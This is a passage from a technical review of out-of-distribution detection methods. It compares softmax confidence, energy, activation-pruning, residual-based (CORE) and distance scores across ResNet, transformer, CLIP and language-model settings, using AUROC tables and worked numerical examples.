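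Some newer detectors adapt while in use. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores the features of inputs that a classifier classifies with low confidence, then reduces the classifier's confidence in later inputs that resemble them. With a ResNet-50, this raised the MSP's AUROC from 80.0% to 82.6% on NINCO and from 72.2% to 77.4% on SSB-hard. The method needs no labels, but unlike the ordinary MSP, it uses a stream of the outliers it has to detect. Its results were also unstable at the start of the stream, when it had stored few examples.

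### Architecture and training recipe

A score that works well on one type of network can fail on another. The table gives AUROCs from *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026), averaged over eight outlier sets, for three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.8% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
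| Maximum logit | 82.2% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| ReAct | 86.2% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| SCALE | 86.7% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| ASH | 83.7% | 36.8% | 53.4% |

The energy score was about three points better than the MSP on the ResNet-50 but slightly worse on both transformers. On ViT-B/16, ASH usually ranked outliers above ID images. Yang, Kim and Bahk explain that removing the smaller activations, as ASH does, suits ReLU networks, in which a few features are strongly active, but not transformers, whose activations are spread more evenly.

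The type of network doesn't fully explain the results either. Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct also got much worse on transformers, but it beats the MSP on both transformers in the table above. The two studies used different trained versions of ViT-B/16 and different sizes of Swin.

The gaps between scores can change with the training recipe alone. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture but different data augmentation. On near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised the MSP from 76.0% to 77.5% and ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blends of different images to the original training images, raised the MSP from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%.

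These effects are easy to miss when a comparison changes several things at once. Krumpl and colleagues point out that earlier studies often varied the architecture or the training dataset, so their own study varied only the training recipe.

### Networks trained on a single kind of image

CIFAR and ImageNet contain varied photographs, but a hospital might train a classifier only on microscope slides. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran tests on eight narrower datasets like this, including microscope images of colon and kidney tissue, satellite images and photographs of rocks. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, leaving out roughly a third of the dataset's classes.

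One group of outliers came from the left-out classes, and the other was unrelated images, such as digits, scenes and chest X-rays. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight datasets.

| Score | New classes of the same kind | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Energy | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| ReAct | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| SCALE | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 72.2% | 87.4% |
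| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 91.2% |
| ViM | 73.7% | 90.8% |

An AUROC of 81.0% is low for outliers that differ from the ID images as much as digits and tissue slides do. To catch 95% of the unrelated images, a detector using the MSP would have to reject 51.3% of the ID images.

Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute this to training, which tends to discard features that don't help to tell the classes apart. For example, if every training image is a tissue slide, the network can classify tissues without the features that distinguish slides from landscapes. In six of the eight datasets, the features varied in about as many effective directions as there were classes, although a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features.

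They prove that scores based on the logits or on feature distances become insensitive to outliers under two main conditions. The outliers must look like ID inputs in the directions that separate the classes, and both outliers and ID inputs must have very little activity in all other directions. The second condition didn't fully hold. In 28 of 30 tests on the six datasets with the fewest effective directions, outliers had more activity outside the class directions than ID images did. This could explain why the Mahalanobis distance still reached 91.2% on average. The features retained some evidence that the images were unrelated, but the logits reflected little of it.

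Their remedy is to train the network to predict both the class labels and part of the output of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a wide range of images. This raised the AUROC on unrelated images from 91.2% to 95.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 81.0% to 84.3% for the MSP. On new classes of the same kind, the AUROC rose to 77.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 76.6% for the MSP.

Using DINOv2's features directly solves only part of the problem. With the Mahalanobis distance, their AUROC was 99.6% for detecting unrelated images but only 62.3% for detecting new classes of the same kind as the known ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues describe detecting such classes as largely unsolved.

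### Adding the features that a logit ignores

CORE tries to recover some of the evidence that the logits miss. If w is the weight vector for the predicted class, Yang, Kim and Bahk split the feature vector φ into two parts:

φ∥ = (φ·w / ‖w‖²) w

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The first part points along w and, together with the bias, fully determines the predicted class's logit. The second part is the residual. For each class, CORE averages the residuals of some training images to get a typical direction. It then computes the cosine between this direction and a new input's residual.

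Suppose the weight vector for "cat" is (1, 0, 0), a typical cat has features (5, 3, 0), and an aeroplane has features (5, 0, 3). Both have a cat logit of 5. The cat's residual is (0, 3, 0), which matches the typical direction, so its cosine is 1. The aeroplane's residual is (0, 0, 3), which is perpendicular to that direction, so its cosine is 0.

CORE rescales this cosine and the energy score so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID training data, then adds them. If the aeroplane has an average energy score but a cosine four standard deviations below the mean, its combined score is −4, while a typical ID image scores about 0.

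The residual, which Yang, Kim and Bahk describe as the part that the classifier discards, is discarded only for the predicted class. It can still affect the other classes' logits and the energy score, so the two parts of the score overlap somewhat, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in two tests.

On the three ImageNet networks, CORE's average AUROCs were 86.7%, 84.3% and 90.7%, compared with 82.0%, 79.3% and 84.0% for the energy score alone. CORE also had the highest average over five combinations of network and training data, at 84.9%. A Mahalanobis distance on normalised features came second with 83.6%, and the MSP had 79.2%.

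Part of CORE's lead comes from needing little data. In the main ImageNet comparison, every method that uses training features had only about 13 images per class. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 44.8% with this subset and 77.8% with the full training set. With all the data, CORE led the normalised Mahalanobis distance on that network by only 0.3 points.

The residual can also make detection worse. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 79.2% for the energy score and 77.4% for CORE. Yang, Kim and Bahk suggest that very similar new classes have residuals in the same directions as the known classes. Another combined detector, ComboOOD, did better than CORE on CIFAR-100 overall (87.7% against 82.1%) but worse on all three ImageNet networks.

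### Softmax confidence in image-text models

CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, can classify pictures without training on a fixed list of classes. It turns the picture and a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into vectors, and compares them by their cosine similarity. Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies a softmax with a temperature to these similarities and uses the largest probability as the score:

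S(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sₖ is the similarity between the picture and the text for class k. If a photograph has similarities of 0.30 to "cat", 0.20 to "dog" and 0.20 to "horse", its score at T = 1 is 0.356. A photograph of an aeroplane with similarities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 to the same labels gets the same score, although it matches every label less well. Like the ordinary MSP, MCM measures how far one label stands out from the others rather than how well any label fits the picture.

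The table compares AUROCs that Wu and colleagues report for ImageNet's classes. The far-OOD column is an average over four outlier sets. CSP is a later method that adds texts unrelated to the known classes.

| Model and score | Far-OOD | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 82.8% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| CLIP, MCM | 90.7% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| CLIP, CSP | 95.8% | 77.7% | 71.9% |

MCM was much better than the ResNet-50's MSP on far-OOD inputs but worse on both near-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues also found that CLIP did clearly better on far-OOD inputs, with mixed results on near-OOD ones. A classifier built on DINOv2's features did better on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs than an ordinary supervised classifier with the same architecture.

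Large-scale pretraining also changes what "out-of-distribution" means. CLIP's training images come from the web and almost certainly include many aeroplanes, so an aeroplane counts as an outlier only because the user's list of classes omits it. These benchmarks therefore test whether a picture belongs to one of the listed classes, rather than whether the model has seen anything like it before.

The objection about extrapolation is weaker here, because training constrained how CLIP represents aeroplanes. But if the only texts are "cat" and "dog", the softmax still divides all the probability between them. With CSP, some of that probability can go to the extra texts, much as it would to a background class, but no example images of outliers are needed. This probably explains why CSP did better than MCM on all three tests.

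### Softmax confidence in language models

"Out of distribution" is also hard to define for language models, because their training text is so broad that we often can't tell whether a question is outside the training distribution. Neither label is correct when a cat-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, but an unfamiliar question usually has a correct answer, so the practical concern is whether the model will get it wrong.

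Plaut and colleagues address that concern with multiple-choice experiments, in which the MSP was fairly good at detecting the more accurate models' mistakes. But the researchers grouped questions by whether the model answered correctly, not by whether the subject appeared in its training data. A model could be confidently wrong about a familiar subject if its training text repeated a common misconception, or it could correctly answer a question unlike any in its training data.

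Results are less encouraging in tests that change the source of the text. In a sentence-pair experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, logit-based scores accepted most of the unfamiliar pairs. But that experiment used BART, which is much smaller than current chat models, as a classifier with three fixed labels, so it provides little evidence about how a chat model's confidence changes when it answers freely.
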